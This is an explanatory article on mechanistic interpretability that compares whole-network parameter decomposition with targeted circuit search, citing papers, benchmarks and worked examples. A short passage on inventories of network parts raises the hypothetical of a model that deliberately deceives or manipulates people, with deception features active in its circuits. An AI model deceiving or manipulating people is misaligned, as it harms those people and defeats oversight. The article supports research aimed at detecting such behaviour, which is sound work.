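# Whole-network parameter decomposition compared with targeted circuit search

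## What it means to account for a whole network

Mechanistic interpretability researchers examine the internal parts of a trained neural network to learn how it turns inputs into outputs. Most of their results come from targeted circuit search, in which they choose one behaviour, such as a language model's writing "her" rather than "his" after "the princess lost", and look for the smallest set of parts that reproduces it. Whole-network decomposition tries to split everything the network has learned into parts at once, without first choosing a behaviour. It is newer and takes far more computation, but it might produce something like a complete list of the network's parts, which a search for one behaviour cannot.

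### Weights, activations and layers

A network's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from each input. The *Paper Summary* of a 2026 decomposition method by Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes activations as a model's thoughts and weights as its code. A researcher who reads the activations learns what the network computed, but still has to work out how it did so.

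A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it carries a list of numbers, called the residual stream, through every layer. Each layer updates the stream twice, first with attention and then with an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention moves information between tokens. It has several heads that run in parallel, and in each head a query matrix and a key matrix determine which earlier tokens to draw on, while a value matrix and an output matrix determine what information to move. The MLP processes each token separately. One matrix maps the stream to a larger set of neurons, a nonlinear function suppresses most negative values, and a second matrix maps the result back. Attention and the MLP both add their output to the stream, so a later layer receives the sum of everything written before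 it.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes a small language model with four layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers, six attention heads per layer and 3,072 neurons per MLP. Each layer has four attention matrices and two MLP matrices. Together, these 24 matrices hold about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. The decomposition does not cover the rest, which are in the table that turns tokens into numbers.

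### Splitting a matrix, and switching pieces off

Any weight matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output, in proportion to what it read. Here is a two-by-two matrix split by columns:

```
| 1  2 |     | 1  0 |     | 0  2 |
| 3  4 |  =  | 3  0 |  +  | 0  4 |
```

The left-hand piece reads the first input number and writes that many copies of (1, 3). The right-hand piece reads the second input number and writes copies of (2, 4). On the input (1, 0) the matrix gives (1, 3), and all of that comes from the left-hand piece. But the same matrix also splits by rows:

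```
| 1  2 |     | 1  2 |     | 0  0 |
| 3  4 |  =  | 0  0 |  +  | 3  4 |
```

Now the input (1, 0) draws (1, 0) from one piece and (0, 3) from the other, and the output needs both.

Infinitely many such splits add up correctly, so choosing between them requires another criterion. If every input in the data has only one nonzero number, the column split needs one piece per input and the row split needs two, which is a reason to prefer the columns. The methods that decompose weights apply this preference for fewer pieces per input to millions of parameters. They treat all the weight matrices as one long vector in what *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) calls parameter space, and look for parameter components, which are vectors in the same space that sum to the original. A rank-one piece of a single matrix is a subcomponent, and several subcomponents, possibly from different layers,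 can make up one component.

Ablation means switching a part off to see whether the output changes. It can also be partial. For example, multiplying the right-hand piece of the column split by 0.5 reduces the output for (0, 1) from (2, 4) to (1, 2), while the output for (1, 0) doesn't change. The multiplier is called the ablation mask. Researchers who ablate activations instead of weights must decide what to put in place of the missing value (zero, an average, or a value from some other prompt), and the result can depend on that choice. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that working on weights has the advantage of needing no such baseline.

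### Why the neurons will not serve as the list

One could account for a whole network by listing its existing parts, the neurons and attention heads. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) grant that a neuron-by-neuron description would be perfectly accurate. They object that it would be needlessly long and that its units would be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things.

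The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features (learned properties of its input) than it has dimensions. For example, a single number can store feature A as a positive value and feature B as a negative one. If only A is present, at strength 0.7, the number is 0.7; if only B is present at that strength, it is −0.7. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, recovers A from the number and B from its negative. The scheme fails only when both features occur together and partly cancel. If each occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, both occur together in one out of ten thousand. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for two features in one dimension, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of their variance as they become rarer, whereas any linear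 readout loses at least half.

Small networks, at least, learn superposition on their own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but when features were rare, they represented extra ones along overlapping directions, which caused some interference. Another network, with 40 neurons, was trained to compute the absolute values of 100 features, and when the features were rare enough, it could do so for more than 40 of them. So superposition can affect computation as well as storage. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what would carry over to real ones. Shi and colleagues add that a polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, because even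 features that do not overlap will look mixed if their directions are not aligned with the neurons.

A whole-network method can't use neurons as its list of parts, because it must be able to return parts that span multiple neurons and attention heads, and more parts than a weight matrix has rows or columns.

### One behaviour, or all of them

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) defines a circuit as a sparse subgraph of a model's components that is causally responsible for a particular behaviour. To search for one, a researcher supplies prompts that bring the behaviour out, a score that measures it and a set of candidate parts. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists the usual tests of the result: the circuit alone should perform like the full model, it should contain nothing superfluous, and it should include every component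 the model uses for that behaviour. Even the last test, completeness, covers only the chosen behaviour and leaves the rest of the network unexamined.

Whole-network decomposition drops the score and uses data like the network's training data to look for parts such that each input needs only a few of them. These parts are meant to be mechanisms, which are pieces of what the network has learned that each do one job and are used on only some inputs. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may be spread over many neurons in several layers, but they contend that one vector in parameter space implements it. Removing that vector changes the output on prompts that use the fact and should leave it unchanged on all others.

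Accounting for a whole network assumes that the network is modular, with distinct parts for distinct inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues state this assumption and point out that without it, nobody could decompose a network into separate functional units. They also concede in a footnote that one must first accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist outside toy networks. A targeted circuit search can succeed even if the network as a whole doesn't divide naturally into parts.

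Some methods fall between whole-network decomposition and targeted circuit search. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, let the user choose a slice of inputs but no score, and decompose only what the network uses on that slice. When they applied their method to the four-layer model above with CSS (web-styling code) as the slice, it returned 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 in use in the full decomposition. A method can also build its parts for the whole network but explain only one prompt at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, treat going from explaining a model's behavior on one example to reasoning about the model in general as a separate, unsolved problem.

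### Precision and coverage

Suppose a network uses ten mechanisms. Method A reports seven parts, six of which are real mechanisms. Method B reports fourteen, including all ten mechanisms. Precision is the share of reported parts that the network uses. Coverage, which statisticians call recall, is the share of the network's mechanisms that the method found.

| | Reported | Correct | Precision | Coverage |
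|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 7 | 6 | 6/7, about 86% | 6/10, or 60% |
| Method B | 14 | 10 | 10/14, about 71% | 10/10, or 100% |

A is the better choice for editing a part of the network, because a part on its list is more likely to be real. To find out what else the network contains, B is better, even though four of the parts it lists are not real.

Coverage depends on the total it is measured against. If a network has ten mechanisms and three of them produce a chosen behaviour, a targeted search that finds exactly those three has 100% coverage of the behaviour and 30% coverage of the network. High coverage is an achievement only when the parts are simple and each input needs few of them. Without those limits, full coverage is easy to reach. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that one could declare the entire model to be a single component and call the decomposition finished.

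Both figures can be calculated only when the correct circuit is known. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore trained a model to implement a known circuit, but had to use indirect scores for ordinary language models. Where the correct circuit is known, targeted searches tend to err by leaving things out. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares three search methods on small synthetic transformers with known circuits, and omissions make up 72%, 75% and 81% of their errors. Part of this may be due to where each method sets its threshold, since a looser threshold reduces omissions but adds false inclusions. These percentages also cover one task's circuit at a time, so they don't show how much of the remaining network a broader method would find.

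### Who needs an inventory

Researchers can explain one known behaviour without cataloguing the rest of the network. The explanation holds if a handful of parts reproduces the behaviour and removing them destroys it. Showing that no other parts could produce the behaviour is harder, because testing one subgraph cannot show whether another would have a similar effect, as *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) notes.

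It is even harder to show that a network doesn't do something. Elhage and colleagues would like grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. Testing cannot settle this, because nobody can run every input or inspect every internal state. Anthropic researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, their online research series, observe that the space of these states grows exponentially with the size of the model. They see no way to search or enumerate it unless it breaks up into independent components. A complete list of components is appealing because it would let researchers make claims such as "no part of this network does X" and could also reveal dangers that nobody thought to look for.

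The list would have to be very nearly complete. A list that covers 99% of 10,000 mechanisms still omits a hundred, and those are unlikely to be a random sample. Methods that learn from data get few examples of rare mechanisms, so they would be expected to miss those that activate only on an unusual trigger. Elhage and colleagues say that safety claims need accounts that hold on the full range of inputs and beyond it.

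They also point out that a model that represents the world will have to represent deception, so the useful claim would be that deception features take no part in certain circuits, not that no such features exist. An inventory of parts therefore has to come with an account of how the parts connect. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a textbook chapter, goes further and objects to the whole programme, which it calls enumerative safety, arguing that risk often comes from high-level behaviour that no single feature carries. This objection applies to checking features one by one for bad ones, but it has less force against an inventory from which researchers can rebuild whole behaviours. Whether any method produces such an inventory is an empirical question.

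### Three meanings of "faithful"

Researchers praise a good explanation of a network as faithful, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In the papers on parameter decomposition, accounting for a whole network first meant that the components sum to the original weights. This is easy to guarantee. Bushnaq and colleagues add a remainder to each matrix's subcomponents, equal to the original matrix minus the sum of those subcomponents. Both splits of the two-by-two matrix above pass this test, so passing it proves little by itself.

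The literature on circuits calls an explanation faithful if it gives the same output as the network. Braun and colleagues point out that components that sum to the network's weights must reproduce its behaviour when all of them are switched on, but different weights can produce the same behaviour, so matching the behaviour does not imply matching the weights. Shi and colleagues describe models that replace the MLPs with sparse substitutes and match the original exactly on a given prompt, but only because an added error term corrects the substitutes' errors.

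Mechanistic faithfulness, the demanding sense, requires the explanation to use the same computation as the network. Suppose two networks output the absolute value of a number x, one by computing ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and the other by computing 2·ReLU(x) − x. They agree on every input, but they can respond differently when a term is deleted. When x is 2, deleting ReLU(−x) from the first network leaves the answer at 2. In the second network the two terms are 4 and −2, so deleting either one makes the answer wrong. An explanation of the second network that used the first network's formula would therefore predict every output correctly but mispredict the effect of deleting a term.

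Ablation can expose such a mismatch if the test is strict enough. Suppose one part pushes an output up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that always removes the supposedly unused parts together will wrongly classify them as unused. Removing just one would shift the output by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that *every* subset of components containing all the important ones be sufficient to compute the output. With 20 unimportant components, there are 2²⁰ such subsets, over a million, for a single input, not counting partial ablations. The methods can't check them all, and they differ in which ones they try.

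### The families of methods

Targeted circuit search mostly relies on activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of the network with its value from another run and measures the effect on the chosen behaviour. Attribution-based parameter decomposition splits the weights into components and uses gradients to estimate which of them matter on each input. Stochastic parameter decomposition works with rank-one subcomponents. It learns a causal importance between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent, which measures how far it must stay on, and checks these values with random ablations. Adversarial parameter decomposition adds ablations chosen to do as much damage as possible.

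The remaining methods leave the weights as they are and train a separate model to replace or describe the network's layers. A transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for an MLP. It maps the MLP's input to its output through units called latents, each meant to activate for one kind of input. Each latent in a cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A crosscoder is a sparse dictionary whose latents describe the activations of several layers, or of several models, at once.

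## How targeted circuit search works and what it can miss

Wang, Variengien and colleagues described the classic targeted search in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). They gave GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across these sentences, the model assigned a higher probability to the indirect object than to the subject 99.3% of the time.

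Besides a task, the search needs a metric and a contrasting input. The metric here was the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", and it averaged 3.56. A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The contrasting sentences used the same template but with three unrelated names, so no name was the right answer.

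In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the contrasting sentence and stores its activations, then runs it on the original sentence while overwriting one head's output with the stored value. This tests whether the head is necessary. If the logit difference falls from 3.56 to, say, 1.5, the head carried information the model uses for the task. If it stays at 3.56, the head looks irrelevant. To test whether a head is sufficient, the researcher runs the model on the contrasting sentence, replaces that head's output with its value from the original sentence, and measures how much of the preference for "Mary" comes back.

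### A circuit of 26 heads

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They looked first for heads that affect the logits directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on. They used a variant called path patching, which changes a head's contribution only along chosen routes and so separates its direct effect from its effects through other heads. They ended up with 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Three classes do the main work:

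1. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) turn the attention of later heads away from "John".
3. Name mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

They tested the copying separately by calculating what each name mover head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Another class of heads, the negative name movers, lowers the score of the right answer instead. The researchers speculate that this makes the model less likely to be confidently wrong.

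To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the contrasting sentences. The circuit's faithfulness score, the share of the logit difference it kept, was 87%. This score is for the 26 heads plus all of the model's MLPs, which the researchers left in place throughout. When they removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

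### Automating the pruning

Finding this circuit took a lot of manual work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the patching step with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It treats the network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. An edge is one node's contribution to the input of a later node. Because all components share the residual stream, there are many edges: about 32,000 in GPT-2 small, counting the query, key and value inputs of each head separately. ACDC then prunes the graph:

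1. Keep all the edges at first, and order the nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At the current node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on the contrasting prompt. Edges removed earlier stay replaced.
3. Compare the resulting predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when they are identical.
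4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold τ, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node. The edges left at the end are the circuit.

Suppose the threshold τ is 0.05 and the divergence so far is 0.10. The search removes an edge if that raises the divergence to 0.12, since the increase is below τ. It then keeps an edge whose removal would raise the divergence from 0.12 to 0.30. The threshold limits the damage from each removal but not the total, so a hundred removals that each increase the divergence by 0.02 can increase it by 2 overall.

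On the indirect-object task, with the threshold τ set to 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads in eight minutes on one GPU. All nine were among the 26 that researchers had found by hand, so precision against the manual circuit was 100% and coverage was 35%. At a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and picked up the negative name movers, along with many heads that the manual analysis had not reported. Conmy and colleagues warn that manual circuits probably both omit important edges and include superfluous ones, so both percentages are approximate. Lowering τ can recover more of the circuit but also add heads that may not belong to it, and the algorithm does not determine where to set τ.

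### The gradient shortcut

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced these runs with an estimate. Let L be the metric, and let e be the activation that an edge carries, with one value on the original (clean) prompt and another on the contrasting (corrupted) prompt. Then:

```
change in L from patching e  ≈  (e_corrupted − e_clean) · ∂L/∂e_clean
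```

The derivative measures how fast the metric changes as the activation moves away from its clean value. If an edge's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0.5 on the corrupted one, and the derivative is 0.4, the estimated change in the metric is −1.5 × 0.4 = −0.6. One backward pass gives the derivatives for all edges, so the calculation takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The method, edge attribution patching (EAP), averages the scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) describes how k can be set by binary search for the smallest set of edges that reaches a target score.

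EAP cannot use KL divergence as its metric because the intact model's divergence from itself is zero, the minimum, where every slope is also zero. Even with a suitable metric, the estimates are rough. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching on a task of completing Python documentation in a four-layer model. The R² was 0.27, so the estimates accounted for about a quarter of the variation in the true effects. Yet EAP recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first to discard most edges, then ACDC on what remains.

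The slope at the clean value may not accurately predict what happens further away, which is one source of error. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes an extension that integrates gradients to make the circuits more faithful. This extension, EAP-IG, takes slopes at several points where the patches are only partly applied.

### When two parts do the same job

All these methods have trouble with redundancy. Suppose two heads output x and y, each either 0 or 1, and a later layer computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y). This is an OR gate, because its output is 1 if either head is on. On the prompt of interest, both are on.

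| | x | y | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| First head off | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second head off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both off | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Patching one head at a time gives both heads a score of zero, although together they produce the whole output. EAP also gives both a zero because it relies on the gradient, and when both heads are on, the ReLU's input is −1, where the function is flat. ACDC does slightly better because it prunes in sequence. It removes the first head it tests, since removing it doesn't change the output. The output then depends on the second head, so ACDC keeps that one. The resulting circuit gives the right output and looks perfectly faithful, but it contains only half of the mechanism, and which half depends on the order of testing. When Conmy and colleagues built this gate into a one-layer transformer, ACDC recovered only one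 of the two inputs, and a gradient-based method they tried recovered neither.

Patching in the restoring direction solves this case. When both heads are off, turning on either one brings the output back to 1, so both get full credit. But this direction misses the inputs to an AND gate, which needs both, because restoring one alone has no effect.

Redundancy of this kind occurs in real models. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. They identified eight of these backup name movers and guessed that they result from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) shows that this compensation can badly distort rankings of heads by importance. Patching had an effect of 0.14 for the primary name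 movers and 0.74 for the backups, so the backups appeared to matter about five times as much. When the researchers also held other downstream heads at their original values so that those heads could not compensate, the effects were 1.16 for the primaries and 0.60 for the backups.

A faithfulness test doesn't reveal such omissions. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same set of heads is removed from both. In the OR example, a circuit that contains only the second head fails this test, because removing that head makes the circuit output 0 while the full network still outputs 1 because of the first head.

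Their circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. They then searched for sets that would maximize the gap and found one that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So even after they had added the backup heads by hand, the circuit was missing something that matters under some ablations. They could not identify what was missing, because most of the damaging sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had matched the full model's performance even more closely than the 26-head circuit did, which is good evidence that faithfulness alone is a poor guide to coverage.

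### How much depends on the test

The 87% figure is also less solid than it looks. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation experiment, including whether to ablate nodes or edges, what values to substitute and which token positions to change. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. Then they retested the indirect-object circuit:

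- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. With edges and the circuit's own token positions, which is closest to what the original researchers had claimed, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.
- Substituting values from individual contrasting prompts, instead of averages over many, lowered it.
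- Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit specifies, lowered it too.

Even the order of averaging changes the result. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 on both, averaging first gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average to 125%. Miller and colleagues also got a higher percentage on the real data when they took the percentage for each prompt first. They found that the circuit matches the model on average but often not on individual prompts. The percentages for the middle half of prompts spanned up to 50 points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent.

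They argue that some of this variation reflects different questions about the network. Setting a head's output to zero also removes any signal it carries that a name should come next, so a circuit that survives this test must include the mechanism for that signal. Replacing the output with its average over sentences that all call for a name preserves the signal, so the circuit only has to choose between names. This seems right, and it means that a circuit is always defined relative to an ablation method as well as a task. But it doesn't justify all the variation, because averaging before dividing, rather than after, doesn't change the question being asked about the network.

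The search is just as sensitive to the choice of metric and replacement values. Conmy and colleagues scored ACDC's edges against the manual indirect-object circuit on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ACDC scored 0.869 with KL divergence as the metric and 0.589 with logit difference. When zeros replaced the contrasting values, the KL divergence score fell to 0.539, though zeros worked better on two tiny networks with known circuits. The gap between metrics is partly due to the negative name movers, which are heads that lower the logit difference. Removing them looks like an improvement when the goal is a high logit difference, and ACDC did not find them at any threshold with that metric.

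The choice of prompts also matters. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports the faithfulness of circuits found with EAP-IG on one task and tested on another. In a Llama model with eight billion parameters, a circuit found on arithmetic scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.04 on indirect objects, as one would hope if the tasks use different mechanisms. A circuit of the same size found on an even mixture of the two tasks scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.84 on indirect objects. A researcher who mixed two behaviours by accident would therefore get a single circuit with a high faithfulness score, and could not tell from the score that it was really two circuits.

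Researchers also cannot rely on faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits, because it can lead them to discard the better circuit after a search has found it. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports experiments that ran each discovery method 30 times per task. The worse of two circuits sometimes had the higher faithfulness score, even when both were the same size and came from the same method.

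### The current methods

The newest method is JuntaLearner, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues published in October 2026 and designed to account for redundancy. Instead of testing heads one at a time, it draws sets of heads, patches each set as a whole and adjusts a learned score for each head to favour sets with large effects. The sets start large, so that a primary head and its backup can be in the same set, and then shrink to separate the heads that matter from the others.

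They compared it with other methods on five tasks in each of three models, the largest being Llama-3.1-8B. They measured faithfulness, the damage to the task when the circuit is removed, and specificity, which is that damage minus the average damage to other tasks. Each score is an average over circuit sizes, weighted toward small circuits, and higher is better. MAttr, or Matryoshka Attribution, is another method from 2026.

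| Method | Removal damage | Faithfulness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Plain patching does surprisingly well. Although it has trouble with backups, it nearly matches JuntaLearner, which was built to handle them. JuntaLearner's clearer advantage is speed on large models. It took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest Llama task, compared with 97 for exact patching, though it was slower on the two smaller models. The results for exact patching, EAP and EAP-IG come from ranking heads by signed effect, which puts heads that work against the answer last. Ranking by absolute size, which would include them, gave lower averages. A method can therefore score well while leaving out heads like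 the negative name movers.

It is too early to call JuntaLearner the best method. Its developers ran the comparison and devised the summary score, and the main experiments cover only attention heads. On the public test set of the MIB benchmark, which method scores best on faithfulness depends on how one summarises the curve across circuit sizes. MAttr leads on two summaries, one of which rewards circuits for overshooting the full model. On a third, which penalises overshooting, JuntaLearner scores 9.1 out of 12 and MAttr scores 1.0.

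### The case for a narrow question

These problems limit what researchers can conclude from a circuit, but the search is still useful. It takes little enough compute to repeat with several metrics and ablations, which is the obvious remedy for much of the sensitivity described above. It also needs no trained dictionary, because it uses the model's own heads and MLPs. Researchers can therefore start with any model whose activations and gradients they can access, and errors can't come from a badly trained replacement for those components.

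The narrow question also makes the answer checkable. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. The rate was 0.4% when the inserted sentence mentioned "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They used the circuit to predict this weakness, though they acknowledge that someone could have found it without the circuit.

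The harder limit is that a search over heads can only return heads, and a head may not be a single mechanism. In the model that completes Python documentation, one head does two different jobs at two different token positions. Researchers who analysed it by hand could tell the jobs apart because they treated each position separately. Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on whole heads to save time, so its output could not show that the head did two jobs.

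## Attribution-based parameter decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced in January 2025, learns its own parts of a network instead of relying on ready-made ones such as heads. It takes a trained network and a large set of ordinary inputs, and returns a list of parameter components. For any input, it also estimates how much each component contributed to the output. The user doesn't have to choose a behaviour, write contrasting prompts or pick a score. So far, APD has only worked on toy networks, partly because each component takes up as much memory as the whole network.

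### Why look among the weights

Training changes only a network's weights, so whatever the network has learned must be in them. Braun and colleagues therefore look for mechanisms in parameter space. A mechanism should lie somewhere between the zero vector, which does nothing, and the vector of the network's own weights, which does everything the network does.

A parameter component can span several neurons, heads and layers, and its weight matrices can have rank higher than one. For example, language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A single rank-two component could operate on the whole circle, whereas a method that returns only single directions would have to split the operation.

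This approach assumes that mechanisms add together in the weights, which Braun and colleagues call parameter linearity. The assumption approximately holds in their toy networks, and they regard whether it holds in larger ones as an open empirical question.

### The shortest description

Attribution-based parameter decomposition chooses among decompositions using the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best description of some data is the shortest one. Here the description records, for each input, how strongly each component affected the output. Suppose there are 1,024 components and each strength takes 8 bits. Recording all of them takes 8,192 bits per input. If only five components had any effect, listing only those five, each with a 10-bit index and an 8-bit strength, takes 90 bits. The principle therefore favors decompositions that use few components per input.

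The same accounting determines when two rank-one pieces belong in one component. If an input uses both, listing them separately takes 36 bits. Merged, they share an index and take 10 + 8 + 8 = 26 bits. But the merged component takes 26 bits even when the input uses only one of the pieces, which would take 18 bits alone. So merging pays if, among the inputs that use either piece, more than four in nine use both. In general:

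```
bits for input x  =  Σ over active components c of [ log₂ C + a · rank(c) ]
```

C is the number of components, a is the number of bits per strength, and rank(c) is the component's rank summed over all its weight matrices. Nothing in the network determines a, which Braun and colleagues treat as a setting for the resolution of the decomposition. As a grows, merging components reduces the description length less often, until every component has rank one. At a = 0, all components merge and the method returns the original network as a single component.

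When Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that developed the method, announced it online, a reader pointed out a gap in this argument. Specifying how strongly to switch on a component takes only one number, however many rank-one pieces the component contains, so higher rank doesn't make the description longer. One of the developers agreed that this part of the mathematics was unsatisfying. The objection seems right. Description length supports using few components per input, but the preference for low rank is a separate assumption about what makes a component simple.

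### Three losses

APD trains the components with three losses. One penalizes components that don't sum to the network's weights, one penalizes using many components on the same input, and one penalizes complex components. Below, θ is the network's weight vector, P_c is component c, and f(x, w) is the output on input x with weights w. s_c is 1 if component c is in use on x and 0 otherwise.

```
faithfulness  =  Σ over all weights of ( θ − Σ_c P_c )²
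minimality    =  D( f(x, θ),  f(x, Σ_c s_c P_c) )
simplicity    =  Σ_c s_c Σ_m |λ_c,m|^p

total loss    =  faithfulness + β · minimality + α · simplicity
```

The faithfulness loss is the squared error between the sum of the components and the original network's parameters. The minimality loss is the distance D, for example squared error, between the original network's output and the output when only the selected components are used.

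The simplicity loss is a Schatten-p penalty, which raises each of a matrix's singular values to a power p (0.9 in most of the experiments) and adds up the results. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces at right angles to one another. The singular values are the strengths of these pieces, and the rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Gradient descent can't reduce the rank directly because rank changes in whole steps, so the loss uses this penalty instead. A matrix with singular values 2 and 0 has a penalty of 2^0.9, or about 1.87, while one with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2, so the lower-rank matrix has the smaller penalty.

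The penalty is computed separately for each weight matrix, so it can be higher for a mechanism spread over two layers than for the same computation in one layer. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which is awkward for a method meant to work regardless of layer boundaries.

### One training step

The components start as random numbers. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Run the original network on a batch of inputs.
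2. Compute the gradient of every output with respect to every weight, and use it to calculate each component's attribution on each input.
3. Keep only the components with the highest attributions, add them together, and run the network again with the sum as its weights.
4. Calculate the three losses and adjust the components to reduce them.

The attribution in part 2 is:

```
A_c(x)  =  √( (1/d) Σ_o ( Σ_i  ∂f_o/∂θ_i · P_c,i )² )
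```

The index i runs over all the weights and o over the d outputs. The inner sum estimates how much removing the component would change output o, assuming the output keeps changing at its current rate. Edge attribution patching uses the same approximation for activations. The formula then squares these estimates, averages the squares over the outputs and takes the square root.

The number of components kept per input, k, is an average over the batch. With k = 1.28 and 2,048 inputs, the method keeps the 2,621 highest attributions in the batch, so an input that needs more components can use more. Part 4 trains the kept components to reproduce the output, which should raise their attributions on similar inputs. A component with slightly higher attributions than the others on some kind of input can therefore come to specialise in it.

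The two-by-two matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) shows how the losses interact. Let the inputs be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let k be 1. On (1, 0), the pieces of the column split contribute (1, 3) and (0, 0), so their attributions are √((1 + 9)/2), or about 2.24, and 0. Keeping the first piece gives exactly the right output. The pieces of the row split contribute (1, 0) and (0, 3), with attributions of 0.71 and 2.12. The method keeps only the second, and the output is (0, 3) instead of (1, 3). Averaged over both inputs, with p = 0.9, the losses are:

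| Decomposition | Faithfulness | Minimality (squared error) | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| By columns | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| By rows | 0 | 2.5 | 4.26 |
| Whole matrix as one component | 0 | 0 | 5.02 |

Faithfulness does not distinguish between the three. Minimality rules out the rows but allows a single component to contain the entire matrix. Only the simplicity loss penalizes that trivial solution.

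### What the sum guarantees

APD is exhaustive in the sense that any weight missing from its components increases the faithfulness loss, at least for the matrices its user chooses to decompose. The search that found the circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small had no such penalty, and it left 118 of the model's 144 attention heads unexplained.

Requiring the components to sum to the network's parameters also limits how many components the method can produce. Two full-strength copies of one mechanism would add up to twice that mechanism's weights in the network. Braun and colleagues argue that this requirement prevents feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries of activation directions yield finer features.

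For a layer that copies a two-dimensional input unchanged, a transcoder could learn three latents for three directions 120 degrees apart, each copying inputs along its own direction at full strength. But three rank-one components along those directions sum to the copying matrix only if each has a strength of two thirds. An input along the first direction then gets two thirds of its output from the first component and the rest from the other two. It needs all three components, and splitting the matrix this way doesn't shorten the explanation for any input.

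### Fully assigned, wrongly divided

Components that sum to a network's weights aren't necessarily the mechanisms the network uses. Braun and colleagues describe a decomposition in which every component but one is a separate expert network, trained from scratch for one of the original network's tasks. The last component is the original weights minus all the experts, so the components sum exactly to the original weights. On every task a single component gives the right output, yet the experts may have nothing to do with how the original network works.

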